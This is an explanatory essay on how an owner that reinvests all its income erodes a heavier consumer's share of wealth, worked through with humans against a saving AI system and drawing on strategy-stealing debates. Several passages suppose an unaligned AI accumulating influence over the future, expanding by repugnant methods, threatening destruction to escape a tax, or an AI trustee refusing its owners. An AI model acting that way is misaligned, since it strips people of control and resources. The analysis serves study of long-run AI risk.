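# How far compounding erodes a spender's share of wealth before growth reaches physical limits

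## The question and the ideas it rests on

Share erosion is the fall in one party's share of total wealth that comes from reinvesting less of its income than another party does. Economists who study inequality have long asked a version of this question, which is what happens if the rich save more than the poor. The idea has gained new interest because humans may come to share an economy with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that hold wealth and want it only for influence over the distant future. Humans want some of that influence too, but they also want to eat, travel and enjoy themselves, and they cannot reinvest what they spend on those things. The share they would lose depends on how much they consume and how much the economy can still grow before it reaches physical limits.

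### A world with two owners

Suppose humans hold 99% of the world's wealth and an AI system holds the remaining 1%. The humans (the spender) consume part of their income every year, and the AI system (the saver) consumes nothing.

Wealth is everything a party owns that has a price, such as factories, land, computer chips and company stock. If the world's wealth is 100 trillion dollars, the humans start with 99 trillion and the AI system with 1 trillion. Income is what that wealth brings in over a year, and the return is income divided by wealth. At a return of 10%, the humans earn 9.9 trillion dollars and the AI system earns 0.1 trillion.

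Consumption is the part of income that a party uses up for its own sake, and reinvestment is the part that goes into buying or building more wealth. The consumed fraction, c, is consumption divided by income. If the humans' c is one half, they consume 4.95 trillion dollars, reinvest the same amount and finish the year with 103.95 trillion. The AI system reinvests everything and finishes with 1.1 trillion.

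A party's share is its wealth divided by all wealth. The humans' share has slipped from 99% to about 98.95%. The change is easier to see in the odds, meaning the spender's wealth (here the humans') divided by the saver's. The odds have fallen from 99 to 1 down to 94.5 to 1, a drop of about 4.5% in a single year. Odds of 9 to 1 correspond to a 90% share, and even odds to 50%. The yearly falls in the odds compound, so the final share depends on how many times wealth doubles rather than how many years pass. The number of doublings depends on whose wealth is counted. At these rates the saver's wealth doubles in a little over seven years and the humans' in about fourteen. The economy as a whole starts out growing at close to the humans' pace because they own nearly all of it.

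In this example, the humans' share of wealth falls even though they end the year almost 5 trillion dollars richer and nobody has taken anything from anyone.

The example also assumes that both owners earn the same return. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out the argument that equally good AI investment advisers would give everyone the same return, so existing fortunes would all grow at one rate and today's inequality would freeze. That conclusion also requires everyone to save at the same rate. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) write that inequality in a fully automated economy would settle at some high level if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved at the same rate and earned the same interest. The two-owner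 example keeps all of these conditions except equal saving.

The humans would consume so much partly because of time preference, the yearly rate at which a party discounts later consumption merely because it is later. Someone with a time preference of 2% values a meal next year at about 98% of the same meal today. An AI system that cares only about the far future has no such reason to spend early.

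### Why the question arises

For most of history, a difference in saving did not compound unchecked, because most income came from work. In Trammell and Patel's example, when the wealthy accumulate more hammers, each extra one adds less, because people have only so many hands to swing them. The return on hammers falls, and wages rise. Income from capital (machines, buildings and other productive wealth) has stayed between roughly 20% and 40% of national income in developed countries, with wages making up the rest. Trammell and Patel expect this check on compounding to fail once machines can do all the work, because more machines would then be useful without more hands. Nearly all income would come from owning things, and a lasting difference in saving would change shares of wealth with no rise in wages to offset it. They make no claim about when such an economy will arrive.

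Their essay is mostly about rich and poor people. The version with an AI system on one side comes from research on AI alignment, which tries to build AI systems that pursue what people want. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) asked what happens if unaligned AI (systems with other goals) controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. One might hope humans would then determine what happens to at least 99% of the universe.

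An argument by Jessica Taylor supports that hope. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI system and as effective at gaining influence, then by symmetry each group should end with as much influence as the AI system, which leaves the humans together with 99%. The argument assumes that whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain long-run influence, a group of humans of similar size can copy, with similar results. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. For example, if the AI system buys a profitable chip factory, humans with aligned AI advisers can buy one like it. Because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run, the influence they gain must be flexible enough that they can decide later what to use it for.

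The name comes from "strategy stealing", a proof technique in game theory. It shows that the second player cannot have a winning strategy in certain games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, and both players would win. The economic version is much looser. Christiano thinks it is not strictly true but close enough to serve as a starting point, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers the most important to be an alignment failure, in which people can build smart AI systems but cannot make them serve human goals.

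Saving comes last on Christiano's list, under the heading of other preferences. It differs from the alignment problem because humans who consume half their income could copy the saver's strategy but prefer not to, whereas humans who cannot build aligned AI are unable to copy it. Christiano also points out that a party concerned only with the future might accept short-term hardship to defend itself, or expand by methods that others find repugnant. Consumption here therefore includes any growth that humans give up for comfort or scruple, which has much the same effect on their share as a larger c but is harder to measure.

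### Owning everything and using everything

Growth cannot continue forever if the matter and energy that anyone can reach are limited. Either of two points could be called the limit of growth. Full appropriation comes when every reachable resource has an owner, whether or not it is yet in use. Saturation comes when every reachable resource is in full use and output can grow no further.

If a company registers title to an asteroid and then leaves it alone for fifty years, the asteroid counts towards full appropriation from the day of registration, but it contributes nothing to output until someone builds a mine there. If every asteroid, planet and star within reach were owned this way, all of them would be claimed while an enormous amount remained to be built. An owner could go on developing what it held, but it could get more asteroids only from another owner.

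The gap between the two moments could be very long. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, has an epilogue in which people hold property rights over cosmic resources. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critical response, describes how some of them buy up other people's galaxies, and how the wealthy end up in control because owners can trade these claims for assets on Earth. Owners can make such trades before anyone has reached the galaxies.

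The economy is currently far from either point. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive around 5% of world income. They presume that this share would rise to 100% as technology approaches its limits and solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Most income today comes from things that saving can multiply, but near saturation it would come from natural resources, which saving cannot multiply. The erosion window, the period in which differences in reinvestment still move shares, is open now, but there is disagreement about when it will close.

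### Why a share might matter when everyone is growing richer

The humans in the example grow richer every year, but Christiano argues that their falling share still matters in the long run. He expects present decisions to affect the distant future mostly by changing how much weight different preferences carry, or by causing extinction. The supply of stars is fixed, and settling space a few decades sooner adds little when astronomical events take billions of years. If the total is fixed, a party's final wealth is its share multiplied by that total, so the distinction between relative and absolute wealth, which is clear during growth, largely disappears once growth ends. A humanity that ends with half of the reachable galaxies has about half as much to work with as one that ends with 99%, however fast its wealth grew along the way.

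*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* uses years of life to illustrate what someone could do with so many galaxies. Making a mansion bigger soon adds little pleasure, but a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and a mind ultimately needs usable energy to keep running. By that reasoning, the owner of a thousand galaxies would live roughly a thousand times as long as the owner of one. According to the essay, even the poorer owner would still live for an extremely long time.

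Relative wealth also gives people bargaining power. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell mentioned people who accumulate wealth for political, philosophical or religious influence, and who can end up in an arms race over what society believes. In such a race, a fortune's influence depends on its size relative to the fortunes on the other side. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a similar contest. Households expect control of future AI labour to go to those with the most wealth, so each saves more to get a larger share. Because they all do this, none gains share, and they all give up consumption for nothing. This result depends on the premise that control of AI labour follows relative wealth.

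Others think absolute wealth is what counts. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* mocks well-off people who fear that somebody else will own a moon 20% bigger than theirs. According to its follow-up, *Open Thread 415*, $25,000 in the stock market today would become $2.5 million if the economy grew a hundredfold. Charity and government could then keep someone with no savings as well off as now by together redistributing 1% of all wealth, and after millionfold growth 0.0001% would be enough. The post concedes that a neighbour's permanently greater wealth might bother people, and it treats oligarchy and the gradual loss of human control as serious dangers separate from personal poverty.

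Much of this disagreement is about what wealth is for. Someone who wants a comfortable life can reach a point where they have enough and a shrinking share matters little, but someone who wants to fill the universe with happy beings never has enough. In the same interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas doubted that many people are insatiable in this way, since the rich have usually sought admiration and then spent their money. Trammell replied that a few insatiable accumulators have always existed, and that their fortunes tended to break up because heirs squandered them or foundations spent them. An AI system that consumes nothing would accumulate wealth with no heirs to squander it.

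The case for absolute wealth also depends on small owners being able to keep what they have. Property is contestable if others can take it by force, vote or legal change, without buying it. *On owning galaxies* treats the idea that today's property rights would survive the arrival of vastly superhuman AI as a failure of imagination. One reader of *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* had a less dramatic worry, that those who own more will pay for laws that take from those who own less. If so, a party with a small enough share could lose its absolute wealth as well. But contestable property can also help a human majority. Christiano notes that the majority might recover its losses by taxing savers, or stop a minority from doing harm instead of copying it.

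### Four views

Writers who have considered how far the spender's share would fall hold four different views.

- Consumption costs a share only once: a party that cares less about the future starts with less weight in deciding it, as when Christiano supposes that the AI system might end with 10% of the influence instead of 1%, and the contest then goes on as before.
- The most patient end up owning nearly everything: as long as growth continues and one party reinvests more than another, the gap between them keeps widening.
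- Erosion stops once everything is owned: after full appropriation a party can gain resources only by buying them from someone else, so shares stay roughly where they then stand.
- Competition continues past the limit: even when output can grow no further, parties can still gain on one another by copying themselves, by force or by changing the law.

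## How a consumed fraction changes shares over time

In the two-owner example, one year at a 10% return lowers the odds from 99:1 to 94.5:1. The odds are easier to follow over many years if we assume that both owners receive and reinvest their income continuously instead of once a year.

### The share formula

Let r be the return that both parties earn. The saver reinvests all its income, so its wealth grows at the rate r. The spender reinvests a fraction 1 − c of its income, so its wealth grows at (1 − c)r. If total wealth at the start counts as 1, then after t years

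saver's wealth = 0.01 × e^(rt)

spender's wealth = 0.99 × e^((1 − c)rt)

where e, about 2.718, is the base of continuous growth. Dividing the spender's wealth by the saver's gives the odds:

odds = 99 × e^(−crt)

Now let G be the saver's growth factor, the number of times larger its wealth has become. G equals e^(rt), so the odds are 99 × G^(−c). If the saver's wealth has doubled n times, G is 2^n, and

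odds = 99 × 2^(−cn)

The spender's share is the odds divided by the odds plus one.

The return r has dropped out of the formula. A higher return makes each doubling arrive sooner, but the odds fall by the same factor in the course of it. Ten doublings of the saver's wealth take about 69 years at a 10% return and about 7 years at 100%, and the humans end up with the same share in both cases. The return can also vary from year to year, as long as both parties earn the same return at any given time. (If income arrives only once a year, r cancels only approximately. At a 100% return and c = 0.5, one year doubles the saver's wealth and multiplies the odds by 0.75, compared with 0.71 under continuous reinvestment.)

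At c = 0.5, the humans' wealth doubles half as often as the saver's, so the odds (the humans' wealth divided by the saver's) halve with every two saver doublings. After 10 saver doublings the odds have fallen from 99 to 99/32, or about 3.1, and the humans' share is about 76%, although they are 32 times richer than at the start. After 20 the odds are 99/1024, and the share is about 9%. The share falls slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The first saver doubling lowers it by 0.4 percentage points, whereas one that starts from equal holdings lowers it by almost 9.

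The parties hold equal shares when the odds equal 1, which happens when 2^(cn) = 99, or cn is about 6.6. Humans who consume half their income reach that point after about 13 doublings of the saver's wealth.

### Saver doublings and economy doublings

Here n counts doublings of the saver's wealth. Growth forecasts usually concern the whole economy, so the number of doublings they give can't be used as n. The saver's wealth doubles more often than the economy does while the saver's share is small. The economy's growth rate is the average of the two parties' growth rates, weighted by their shares. At c = 0.5 it starts at 0.505r, so the saver's wealth doubles about twice in the time the economy takes to double once.

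To convert between the two, let F be the growth factor of the whole economy. The spender's wealth grows by a factor of G^(1 − c) while the saver's grows by G, so

0.99 × G^(1 − c) + 0.01 × G = F

Suppose the economy doubles 10 times, so that F = 1024, and c is 0.5. Then G^(1 − c) is the square root of G. Call it x, so that G is x²:

0.99x + 0.01x² = 1024

Multiplying by 100 and rearranging gives

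x² + 99x − 102,400 = 0

and the quadratic formula gives

x = (−99 + √(99² + 4 × 102,400)) / 2 ≈ 274.3

G is therefore about 75,200, which is 16.2 saver doublings. The humans hold 0.99 × 274.3, or about 271.6, out of a total of 1024. Their share is about 27%. Someone who put n = 10 into the share formula would have got 76%. (For most other values of c the equation has no such neat solution, but a computer can solve it numerically.)

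The saver starts with 1% of wealth, so after the saver's wealth grows by a factor of G and the economy by a factor of F, the saver's share is 0.01G/F. That share cannot exceed 100%, so G/F cannot exceed 100, and the saver's wealth can double at most about 6.6 more times than the economy does. Confusing the saver's doublings with the economy's therefore matters a great deal over 10 economy doublings and much less over 100.

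The table gives the break-even point in both counts for different values of c.

| Consumed fraction (c) | Saver doublings until level | Economy doublings until level | Size of the economy when level (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 1.8 × 10^18 |
| 0.25 | 26.5 | 20.9 | 1.9 million |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 7.6 | 196 |
| 0.75 | 8.8 | 3.2 | 9.2 |
| 0.9 | 7.4 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

If humans consume 90% of their income, the economy only has to grow a little more than threefold before the AI system owns half of it. If they consume 10%, the economy has to grow by a factor of almost two billion billion, and physical limits may prevent that much growth.

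A similar calculation in economist Thomas Piketty's *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution* (2016) gives a result more favorable to the spender. A family that lives off its wealth must reinvest a fraction g/r of its income to keep pace with the economy, where g is the economy's growth rate and r is the return on wealth. With a return of 5% and growth of 1%, the family can consume 80% of its income and its wealth will still grow as fast as the economy.

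The humans in the two-owner example cannot rely on this rule for long, because g rises over time. At the start g/r is 0.505, so by reinvesting half their income they save slightly too little to keep their share constant. As the saver's share rises, the economy's growth rate climbs towards r, and after 10 economy doublings g/r is about 0.87. Reinvesting 87% of their income at that point would still not hold their share steady, because the extra saving would make the economy grow faster. An owner can keep a constant share against a party that reinvests everything at the same return only by also reinvesting everything.

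### Differences in returns and in the starting share

A lasting difference in returns has the same effect as a difference in saving. Suppose that both parties reinvest everything, but the saver earns 10% and the spender earns 9%. The spender's wealth then grows at nine tenths of the saver's rate, exactly as it would if both earned 10% and the spender consumed a tenth of its income. More generally, if the spender earns k times the saver's return, the formula still works with c replaced by

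1 − (1 − c)k

Earning a lower return than the saver matters more to a spender who consumes less. If the spender earns 90% of the saver's return (k = 0.9), one who consumes half its income reaches break-even after 12 saver doublings instead of 13, while one who consumes a tenth reaches it after 35 instead of 66. A spender can offset its consumption by earning 1/(1 − c) times the saver's return, which is 11% higher at c = 0.1 and twice as high at c = 0.5.

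Trammell and Patel give reasons to expect such gaps between large and small investors. Some investments carry fixed costs, and the fastest-growing firms are often private and closed to the public. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. It's unclear which side this would favour in the two-owner example. Humans who pooled their 99% would be by far the largest investor, but humans with billions of small accounts might get worse terms than a single AI system with 1%.

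Poor forecasting also acts like extra consumption. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, study traders who bet against one another. They take the logarithm of the ratio between two traders' wealth shares, which turns repeated multiplication into addition, and measure impatience and forecasting error in the same units. Each trader's survival index is the logarithm of their discount factor minus the relative entropy of their beliefs, which measures how far their probabilities are from the true ones. The discount factor measures patience, and in the paper's main example it equals the fraction of wealth (not income) that a trader reinvests each period.

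For example, suppose a trader believes a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time. The relative entropy is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. Per toss, the mistake costs the trader about as much as reinvesting 2% less of its wealth. In markets where traders can bet on every possible event, the trader with the highest index eventually holds nearly all the wealth, so a very patient trader with somewhat wrong beliefs can outlast an accurate but less patient one. An AI system that forecast badly would lose some of the advantage it gained by consuming nothing.

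The starting share determines the starting odds, the number 99 here, but not how fast the odds fall. If the AI system began with 0.1% of wealth, the odds would start at 999 to 1, and at c = 0.5 the parties would have equal wealth after about 20 saver doublings. If it began with 10%, the odds would start at 9 to 1, and they would have equal wealth after about 6. Making the saver's starting share ten times smaller delays break-even by roughly 3.3/c saver doublings, or about 7 at c = 0.5 and 33 at c = 0.1.

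### Assumptions and their effects

The formula assumes equal returns, a constant c, secure property, no transfers, and returns that do not fall as capital accumulates.

If AI systems invest better than humans, the humans' share will erode faster than the assumption of equal returns implies. One reader of Trammell and Patel's essay expects this, arguing that rapid technological change creates new forms of capital and that AI systems will know more about them than humans do. Trammell and Patel allow that some investors may profit from private knowledge early on, but they expect that knowledge to lose its value as the world changes. A temporary advantage would lower the ratio of the humans' share to everyone else's only while it lasted, but the loss could still be large if wealth doubled many times in that period.

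Assuming a constant c probably makes erosion look too fast, mainly because people consume different fractions of their income. Suppose that half of human wealth belongs to people who consume 20% of their income and half to people who consume 80%. The average is 50%, as in the running example, but after 20 saver doublings humans still hold about 76% of all wealth, rather than 9%. Almost all of that 76% belongs to the thrifty group, whose wealth has grown much faster. Using a single value of c ignores this shift, and the error grows with every doubling.

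Saving habits can also change within a family or an institution. Piketty lists differences in the taste for saving, bad investments and the division of estates among many children among the shocks that have kept wealth inequality from growing without limit. If c changes over time, the formula needs its average over saver doublings. Five saver doublings at 0.9 and five at 0.1 lower the odds as much as ten at 0.5. An AI system whose goals never changed would keep the same taste for saving, though it could still make bad investments. Humans might also come to consume more. Blume and Easley describe markets in which over-optimistic traders bid up asset prices so far that traders with correct beliefs prefer to consume now and eventually lose their share because they saved too little.

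Leaving out capital gains also leads to overestimates of c. In *The rise of capital inequality and the decline in capital taxation*, the economist Gabriel Zucman calculates next year's wealth by adding saving to this year's wealth and multiplying the sum by a factor for the change in asset prices. Someone who spends every dividend therefore still gets richer if share prices rise. If a portfolio returns 10% a year, 4 points from dividends and 6 from higher prices, an owner who spends the dividends and sells nothing has a c of 0.4, not 1. Similarly, spending that buys lasting influence may reduce a person's wealth without reducing their say over the future. Piketty points out that food and clothing take up only a tiny part of large fortunes, whose owners mostly spend on influence, prestige and power.

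If property is insecure, the formula may overstate erosion, because a human majority could take the saver's wealth, or understate it, because the saver could take the majority's.

Transfers would mostly help the humans, at least if humans control the government. A tax that took a fraction c of the saver's income would lower its growth rate to (1 − c)r, the same as the humans', and shares would stay constant even if the government wasted the revenue. A tax on consumption would collect nothing from an AI system that consumed nothing. Trammell and Patel also consider a minimum spending rule like the one for US foundations, which must spend 5% of their assets each year. Such a rule would make the saver spend half its income at a 10% return but only a twentieth at a 100% return, so a rule that kept shares constant in a slow economy would have little effect in a fast one.

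Taxes on capital also become harder to enforce when returns are high. In an example from the same essay, an investor with equal holdings in two countries responds to a tax rise in one by sending all new investment to the other. The low-tax country holds twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade at a 5% return, but after less than a year at 100%. Christiano also worries about transfers in the other direction, in which people hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. This would reduce their share on top of anything they lost through consumption.

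If returns fall equally for everyone and both parties live entirely off their wealth, the formula still holds for each doubling of the saver's wealth, but the doublings take longer, so erosion per year is slower than it would be at a constant return. If returns fall because labour is scarce, wages rise, and the humans receive income that does not depend on their wealth. Erosion per doubling is then slower too, and may stop altogether.

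Zucman gives a formula for the level at which a spender's share of wealth would stop falling. In a long-run steady state, a group's share of wealth equals its share of income multiplied by its saving rate relative to the average. Suppose humans receive 80% of all income, most of it wages, and save a tenth of it, while the saver receives the other 20% and reinvests it all. The average saving rate is 28%, and the humans' share of wealth is 0.8 × 0.1/0.28, or about 29%. They could keep that share indefinitely while consuming 90% of their income. Without wages, and with equal returns, the humans' share of income equals their share of wealth, so the formula holds only if both parties save at the same rate or one of them owns everything.

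## The view that consumption costs a share only once

According to the share formula, the AI system catches up with humans who consume nine tenths of their income after its wealth doubles about seven times. Christiano considered the same two owners in 2019 and expected the humans to lose much less. He listed eleven ways strategy-stealing could fail, the last of which is that people care about many things besides their influence over the distant future. If the AI system spends all its resources on that influence and humans spend a tenth of theirs, he would not be surprised if the AI system ended up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He calls this a one-time advantage and thinks the contest then continues as before.

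His 10% is rounded. A tenth of 99 is 9.9, so the AI system would have 1 part in 10.9, or about 9.2%. Humans would then keep the other 91% or so by copying the AI system's strategy.

Christiano reaches this view by counting only people's preferences about the long term. This in effect treats each person as two owners, one who wants to consume now and one who wants influence over the long-term future. The first owner's spending doesn't reduce the second's influence, because that money would never have bought any. But Christiano does not say whether people divide their wealth between the two owners once or every year, and how much of their share they lose depends on which it is.

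### One division or a yearly one

Suppose humans divide their 99 units of wealth once, putting 89.1 into a consumption pot and 9.9 into a long-run pot that reinvests everything it earns and that nobody may draw on. The AI system also reinvests everything it earns on its 1 unit. At a return of 10%, the long-run pot holds 10.89 units after a year and the AI system holds 1.1, so the ratio is still 9.9 to 1. It stays there as long as both earn the same return. The humans can live on the consumption pot's income of about 8.9 units a year and leave the 89.1 untouched.

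If humans instead keep all their wealth in a single fund and consume nine tenths of its income every year, the first year is the same as with two pots. They earn 9.9 units, consume 8.91 and reinvest 0.99. The arrangements differ once the reinvested 0.99 earns income, because humans with two pots reinvest all of that income, while humans with a single fund consume nine tenths of it.

| Saver doublings | Humans' share of all wealth, two pots | Humans' share of all wealth, single fund (c = 0.9) |
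|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| 5 | 92.7% | 81.4% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 16.2% |
| 20 | 90.8% | 0.04% |

The humans with a single fund get higher consumption in return for their lost share. Their yearly consumption doubles over the first ten saver doublings and again over the next ten, while consumption from the two pots stays at its starting level.

The share formula covers both cases if S stands for the sum of the consumed fractions over all saver doublings so far:

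odds = 99 × 2^(−S)

With a single fund, S grows by 0.9 at every saver doubling and has no upper limit. With two pots, c starts at 0.9 but falls towards zero, because the humans' consumption is fixed while their income grows. S therefore approaches a limit of about 3.3. Since 2^(−3.3) is about one tenth, the odds settle at 9.9.

Consumption therefore costs a share only once if S has a ceiling, and a falling c does not guarantee one. If humans consumed half their income after one saver doubling, a third after two, a quarter after three and so on, S would still grow without limit, though so slowly that the parties would draw level only after about 750 saver doublings. If c stays at 0.9, humans lose the factor of ten in Christiano's estimate within the first 3.7 saver doublings and another factor of ten in every 3.7 after that.

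An undated post called *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* makes the same distinction with an investor who has $100 and mistakenly gives $50 to a rival firm. If the two then grow at the same rate, the investor's share falls to half and stays there. If the rival triples its money every year while the investor only doubles theirs, the investor's share tends to zero (it would be under 2% after ten years). The post is about differences in skill, but a difference in saving works the same way. It also points out that an AI system might not save at all. If humanity lost 10% of its power to an AI system that only turned the resources into paperclips, the loss would stop at 10%, because paperclips bring no further power.

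Even with two pots, the long-run pot has to grow as fast as the AI system's wealth, and it might not, because humans may object to some of the methods the AI system uses to expand. Christiano thinks strong enough scruples would probably make strategy-stealing fail, unless the majority agreed to crush anyone unscrupulous. If scruples lowered the long-run pot's return by a tenth, the AI system would catch up with it after about 33 saver doublings, or about 330 if they lowered it by a hundredth. Christiano expects such effects to be small, because most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but he says he is not confident of this.

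In a comment on the post, Lukas Finnveden described another way humans' share could shrink. A small group has less reason than a large one to pay for things that benefit everyone, such as a lower risk of extinction, but it benefits just as much when the large group pays. If humans paid for these things every year out of the wealth they had set aside for the long run, that wealth would grow more slowly than the AI system's, even if they consumed none of it.

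### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai called the argument "too glib". He argued that people might conclude, after enough reflection, that they should have given their long-term preferences much more weight. In that case, even a single loss could deprive them of much of the value the universe might have had for them. Dai also doubted that the loss would happen only once.

The size of a single loss would depend on how much human wealth is set aside for the long run. If a tenth is set aside, humans keep about 91% of long-run influence. If a hundredth is, they keep about half, and if a thousandth is, only 9%. A tenth may well be too generous an estimate. Christiano argues in his 2013 essay *Why might the future be good?* that selection favours patience, but he also writes there that most of people's preferences today seem to be about what happens to them in the near term.

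Reflection would also have to come early. After ten saver doublings, the long-run pot would hold more than 10,000 units. Humans who changed their minds then could add the entire consumption pot of 89.1 units, but this would raise the ratio only from 9.9 to just under 10. Adding the same 89.1 units at the start would have made the ratio 99.

Christiano largely agreed with the worry about size. He replied that people might not understand or care about the long-term future, and that AI would give them new opportunities to mess it up. He was less concerned about people dropping out of the competition than about the voluntary transfers to unaligned AI described earlier. He did not address Dai's doubt that the loss would happen only once.

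The second part of Dai's objection concerns AI systems that advise people. An adviser is corrigible, roughly, if it accepts correction and respects what its user wants now. If users are mistaken about their long-term interests, a corrigible adviser will go along with those mistakes and do worse than an AI system that plans for the long term without such restraint. Applied to saving, the objection is that a corrigible adviser would help its user spend nine tenths of their income if asked.

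Christiano answered that he had broader wishes in mind than Dai supposed, such as a user wanting the AI to make money and then make sure the user stays in control of the company and its profits. He later explained that he meant the preferences a person would have on reflection. An adviser that served those preferences might warn against spending too much, or refuse to help, but this only helps if the spending is a mistake. Abram Demski pointed out in the same discussion that people do, on reflection, like the taste of junk food, and that they avoid it out of concern for later. Christiano replied that he seldom thinks about preferences of that kind, for something in the near future wanted purely for its own sake. Consumption in the two-owner example is wanted in this way, so an adviser has no mistake to correct if the spender has thought it over and still prefers a good life now to a larger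 share of the galaxies.

In another comment, Dai objected that the advantage may not be one-time if people's values are inconsistent over time. A person with such values might sincerely resolve today never to touch the long-run pot, then want to spend some of it next year. Suppose humans occasionally reopen the pot and move half of it into consumption each time. The ratio falls from 9.9 to 5.0, then to 2.5 and 1.2, and at the fourth reopening the AI system moves ahead. Each decision might look like a one-time division to the people making it. Dai said he had not yet worked out how much this mattered, and Christiano replied to other points in the comment but not to this one.

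Human institutions have not been good at keeping such resolutions. In his 2013 essay, Christiano describes a foundation meant to last for generations. It can expand only by hiring, so its values slowly drift back towards those of the people it hires from. He expects machine intelligence to loosen this constraint, since a machine's values could stay fixed. An AI trustee might therefore protect the long-run pot better than any human board. But Dai's worry about corrigibility applies again here, because the trustee could keep the pot closed only by refusing its owners' requests for money, and it would then no longer be under their control in the ordinary sense.

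### Taxing the savers

Christiano adds that a majority might take back even the one-time advantage, for example by taxing savers. With two pots, humans could do this with a single levy that moved about 89% of the AI system's wealth into the long-run pot, restoring the ratio to 99 to 1. With a single fund and a c of 0.9, the same levy would only delay the decline, since the ratio would fall tenfold again over the next 3.7 saver doublings. Humans would need to repeat the levy, or tax about 90% of the AI system's income for as long as growth lasted.

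A tax on all savers would also reduce the long-run pot. If it took the same fraction from the pot and the AI system, their ratio would stay at 9.9 to 1 until the revenue was distributed. To change the ratio, the tax has to fall only on the AI system, or the revenue has to go to humans who reinvest it. If humans consumed nine tenths of the revenue, as they do with their other income, a tax on both would have to take almost 99% to restore the original odds.

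The humans could support such a tax without caring about the distant future, because it would pay for consumption now. But they would need to act together, and Christiano lists two reasons this could be hard. First, AI systems may have values that are easier to state precisely, which would help them form coalitions. He thinks humans who want flexible influence still have reasonable ways to cooperate, such as lotteries and votes. Second, a minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets an even split, and a majority that wants the world to survive cannot make the same threat. Christiano has no strong view on how serious this problem is but can imagine it being a big deal. An AI system facing the loss of 89% of its wealth would have an obvious reason to make such a threat.

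If the power to tax depends on wealth, humans with a single fund lose it after about seven saver doublings, and the AI system could then tax them. If it depends on votes, humans could keep it for longer, provided the law still binds an owner richer than everyone else combined.

In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) considers what it would take to hold back value systems that have a competitive advantage. His examples are harsher than a tax and include bans on creating certain agents and enforced limits on growth. He thinks such control would require intense foresight and would have to survive conflicts inside the governing system and changes in its values. People who try to build a good version might end up with a totalitarian or stagnant one. He still concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of this control, at least against agents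 that value only growth and consuming resources.

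## The view that the most patient end up owning nearly everything

With two pots, the humans' long-run pot keeps pace with the AI system, while the consumption pot shrinks to almost nothing as a share of world wealth. Christiano had predicted something similar in his 2013 essay, six years before he wrote about strategy-stealing. He reasoned that anyone who cares about the future has reason to survive and to gather and defend resources, whatever they eventually mean to do with them. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves would behave much alike for a long time. Selection among agents who can plan this way would favour patience but not any particular goal.

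He expected this to happen in finance, where patient investors end up with more money, and in politics, where people who care about government a century from now would give up victories today. After a thousand years, people's wishes about their own near future would count for very little.

The most patient have not come to own nearly everything so far, and Christiano offered two reasons. Animals, including humans, mostly pursue short-term goals and rarely work backwards from a distant outcome. Parents also cannot choose their children's values, so a patient person's influence shrinks with each generation. AI could remove both obstacles. He accepted that other obstacles might last indefinitely, but still considered the rise of patience one of the safest predictions about the distant future.

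### Patient people with other aims

Neil Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, examines this argument with the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to track how groups gain and lose ground:

dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the population's average rate. If f is the growth rate of a party's wealth, the equation gives the same result as the share formula. Crawford starts with "aligned longtermists", people who care about the far future and roughly share Christiano's values. If they are 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5 while everyone else spreads at 1, they make up 10% after five time steps and 60% after ten.

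Crawford then adds a group of fanatics who care just as much about the future but want something terrible. They start at 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8. The aligned longtermists peak at just over 20% after about eight steps, then decline as the fanatics take over. Crawford does not claim that any fanatical group would keep such a lead for long, and he thinks nobody has a principled way to estimate these rates. His example undermines Christiano's hope that it would be good news if the most patient won, but it does not refute the claim that they will win, since the fanatics are patient too.

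Another of his objections does challenge the claim itself. People who care about the far future tend to worry about unintended consequences and about whether they would endorse their own values on reflection. So they may hesitate to do anything drastic, while people with short-term aims reshape institutions for their own benefit and affect the future without meaning to. This objection seems stronger for politics than for wealth, because caution might stop an owner from locking in a constitution for the galaxy but gives them little reason to spend their dividends.

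### Why accumulation used to correct itself

Trammell and Patel's argument concerns only capital, and it includes an explanation of why the most patient families don't already own everything. The explanation turns on whether capital and labour are complements or substitutes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is about 2. When σ is constant,

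capital income ÷ wages is proportional to (capital per worker)^(1 − 1/σ)

If σ is below 1, capital and labour are gross complements. The exponent is negative, so accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income. Suppose σ is 0.5 and capital owners receive 40% of income. If capital per worker doubles, the ratio of the return on capital to wages falls to a quarter of its old level, and the owners' share drops to 25%. If σ is 2, capital and labour are gross substitutes. The same doubling then raises the owners' share to about 49%, and ten doublings raise it to about 96%.

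Trammell and Patel illustrate the first case with a desert where a few people own every oasis. An owner who digs another well earns more. But if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water collapses, their combined income falls, and everyone who drinks water benefits.

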